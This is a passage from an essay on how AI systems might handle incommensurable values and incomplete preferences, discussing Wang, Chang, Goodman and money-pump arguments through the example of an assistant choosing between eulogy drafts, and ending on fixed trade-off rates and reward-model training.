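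Even if a machine could resolve hard choices, Wang isn't sure that developers should let it. A system that can revise its goals might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. People may also want to reserve some value trade-offs for themselves. But Wang also suggests that randomising cuts the link between a system's internal state and its actions. If we wanted to hold AI systems accountable for hard choices, the systems would have to resolve those choices rather than choose at random.

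That last argument is weak for current systems, because people can hold the developer accountable for the decision to randomise. Wang lists three responses: deferring to a human, picking arbitrarily, and letting the AI resolve the choice. This list also leaves out a rule that people adopt after deliberation and a machine then applies. Such a rule doesn't give the machine a preference, but it handles the driving and transplant cases without giving the machine new autonomy.

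Wang's criticisms of Goodman and Chang are better. Chang writes that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input", but Wang objects that doing so is often unsafe or pointless. Chang doesn't specify whether she means language models or systems that act directly, and Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. Neither explains why AI must recognise hard choices when people have long relied on ordinary software that doesn't. Wang also thinks it unhelpful to define hard choices by an agent's reasons and then apply that definition to machines, which don't respond to reasons.

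Wang answers the question about ordinary software by arguing that an old problem is more serious in AI systems because they are more general and less closely supervised. The complaint that Goodman and Chang offer no constructive proposal is less fair to Chang, whose team is building one. Wang's view of language models as advisers that aren't really choosing between a user's options is also open to question. A model that writes only one opening has selected it for the user, and training has shaped that selection by scoring the openings themselves.

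### Swapping into a worse draft

The main argument for ranking everything anyway is that an incomplete ranking can lead to a bad sequence of choices. A writing assistant that is willing to swap between unranked drafts can replace A+ with B and then B with A, which leaves it with a worse draft. If someone then offers to restore A+ for a small fee, the assistant has reason to pay, and the sequence can start again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. A complete ranking prevents it. With scores of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+, the assistant would refuse to replace A+ with B. Broome used the same two swaps as evidence that "better" is vague, but here they support the claim that an agent should have complete preferences whatever the truth about value.

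The assistant was free to refuse either swap. If it tosses a coin each time, it ends up with A a quarter of the time. It can avoid the loss by adding a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down A+ when it accepted B, so it must now refuse A, which is worse than A+, and keep B. It may still move to B+ or return to A+, because neither is worse than anything it has rejected.

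This repair has drawbacks. The assistant has to remember what it turned down, which is easy within one conversation, where it can reread the earlier drafts, but harder across several. Its choices also depend on its history. Suppose two assistants hold B and are offered A. The one that began with A+ must refuse, while the one that began with B may accept, even though they now have the same options. Anyone who thinks only the available options should matter will object. The rule can also become impossible to follow. If the assistant loses A+ and the family then forbids jokes, the only draft left may be A, which the rule forbids.

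In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out that orthodox theory counts such agents as irrational and gives them no advice, although incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. They argue for revising the theory to cover these agents. The repaired assistant supports their case because it avoids the sure loss without ranking every pair.

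*Why Not Subagents*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues the opposite, that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. A commenter replies that the argument covers only a "myopic veto rule", under which an agent refuses any trade that one of its utility functions ranks lower than what it has. The repaired assistant falls between these two positions. After giving up A+ for B, it acts as if B were better than A, but it can still choose either A+ or B.

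### Whether every choice sets a rate of exchange

Another objection, from a reader's comment on McCay's AI safety forum post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, is that anyone who acts is already trading values off against each other, so refusing to rank them is only a pretense. If almost every action trades one incommensurable good for another, the reader argues, someone who took incommensurability seriously could never act. But this follows only if a person isn't allowed to choose between unranked options, and the granddaughter may choose either opening.

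The same reader adds that we should act as though the options were comparable, because if they aren't, we have no reason to choose either way. That goes too far, since B's wit is still a reason to choose B even if the two can't be compared. But the argument does support a way to break ties. Someone who suspects that one opening may be better can choose it, and loses nothing if the two can't be ranked. This doesn't help someone who has no idea which would be better.

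A single choice is very weak evidence of the rate at which an assistant trades warmth for wit. With the usual scores for each, choosing A+ over B fits any weight on warmth of at least 1/4, and choosing A over B fits any weight of at least 1/2. If an assistant chooses A over B for one family and B over A+ for another, no single weight fits both choices, because the second requires a weight of at most 1/4.

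That inconsistency can lead to a worse overall result. Suppose the two families have the same needs. The first has A and could swap it for B, and the second has B and could swap it for A+. An assistant that refuses to swap unranked drafts leaves them with A and B. If it had accepted both swaps, they would have had B and A+, which is the same wry opening and a better warm one. Remembering rejected options doesn't prevent this, because when the assistant kept each draft, that draft was not worse than anything it had turned down.

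Any fixed rate that gives some weight to both qualities would have prevented it. More generally, if a developer judges policies by their average warmth and wit and can mix policies at random, every policy that no other beats on both averages maximises some weighted sum of the two. This is a good argument for consistency when one system serves many people.

This argument doesn't show that A+ is better than B, and it doesn't identify a correct rate, since every rate that gives weight to both qualities avoids the loss. Neither family has grounds for complaint, because neither got an opening worse than the one it missed. The loss exists only for someone who cares about the two eulogies together. A developer who adopts a rate to avoid the loss should record it as a policy and keep the resulting choices out of the preference data. Otherwise the next reward model will learn the developer's rate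 as if readers had preferred those answers.
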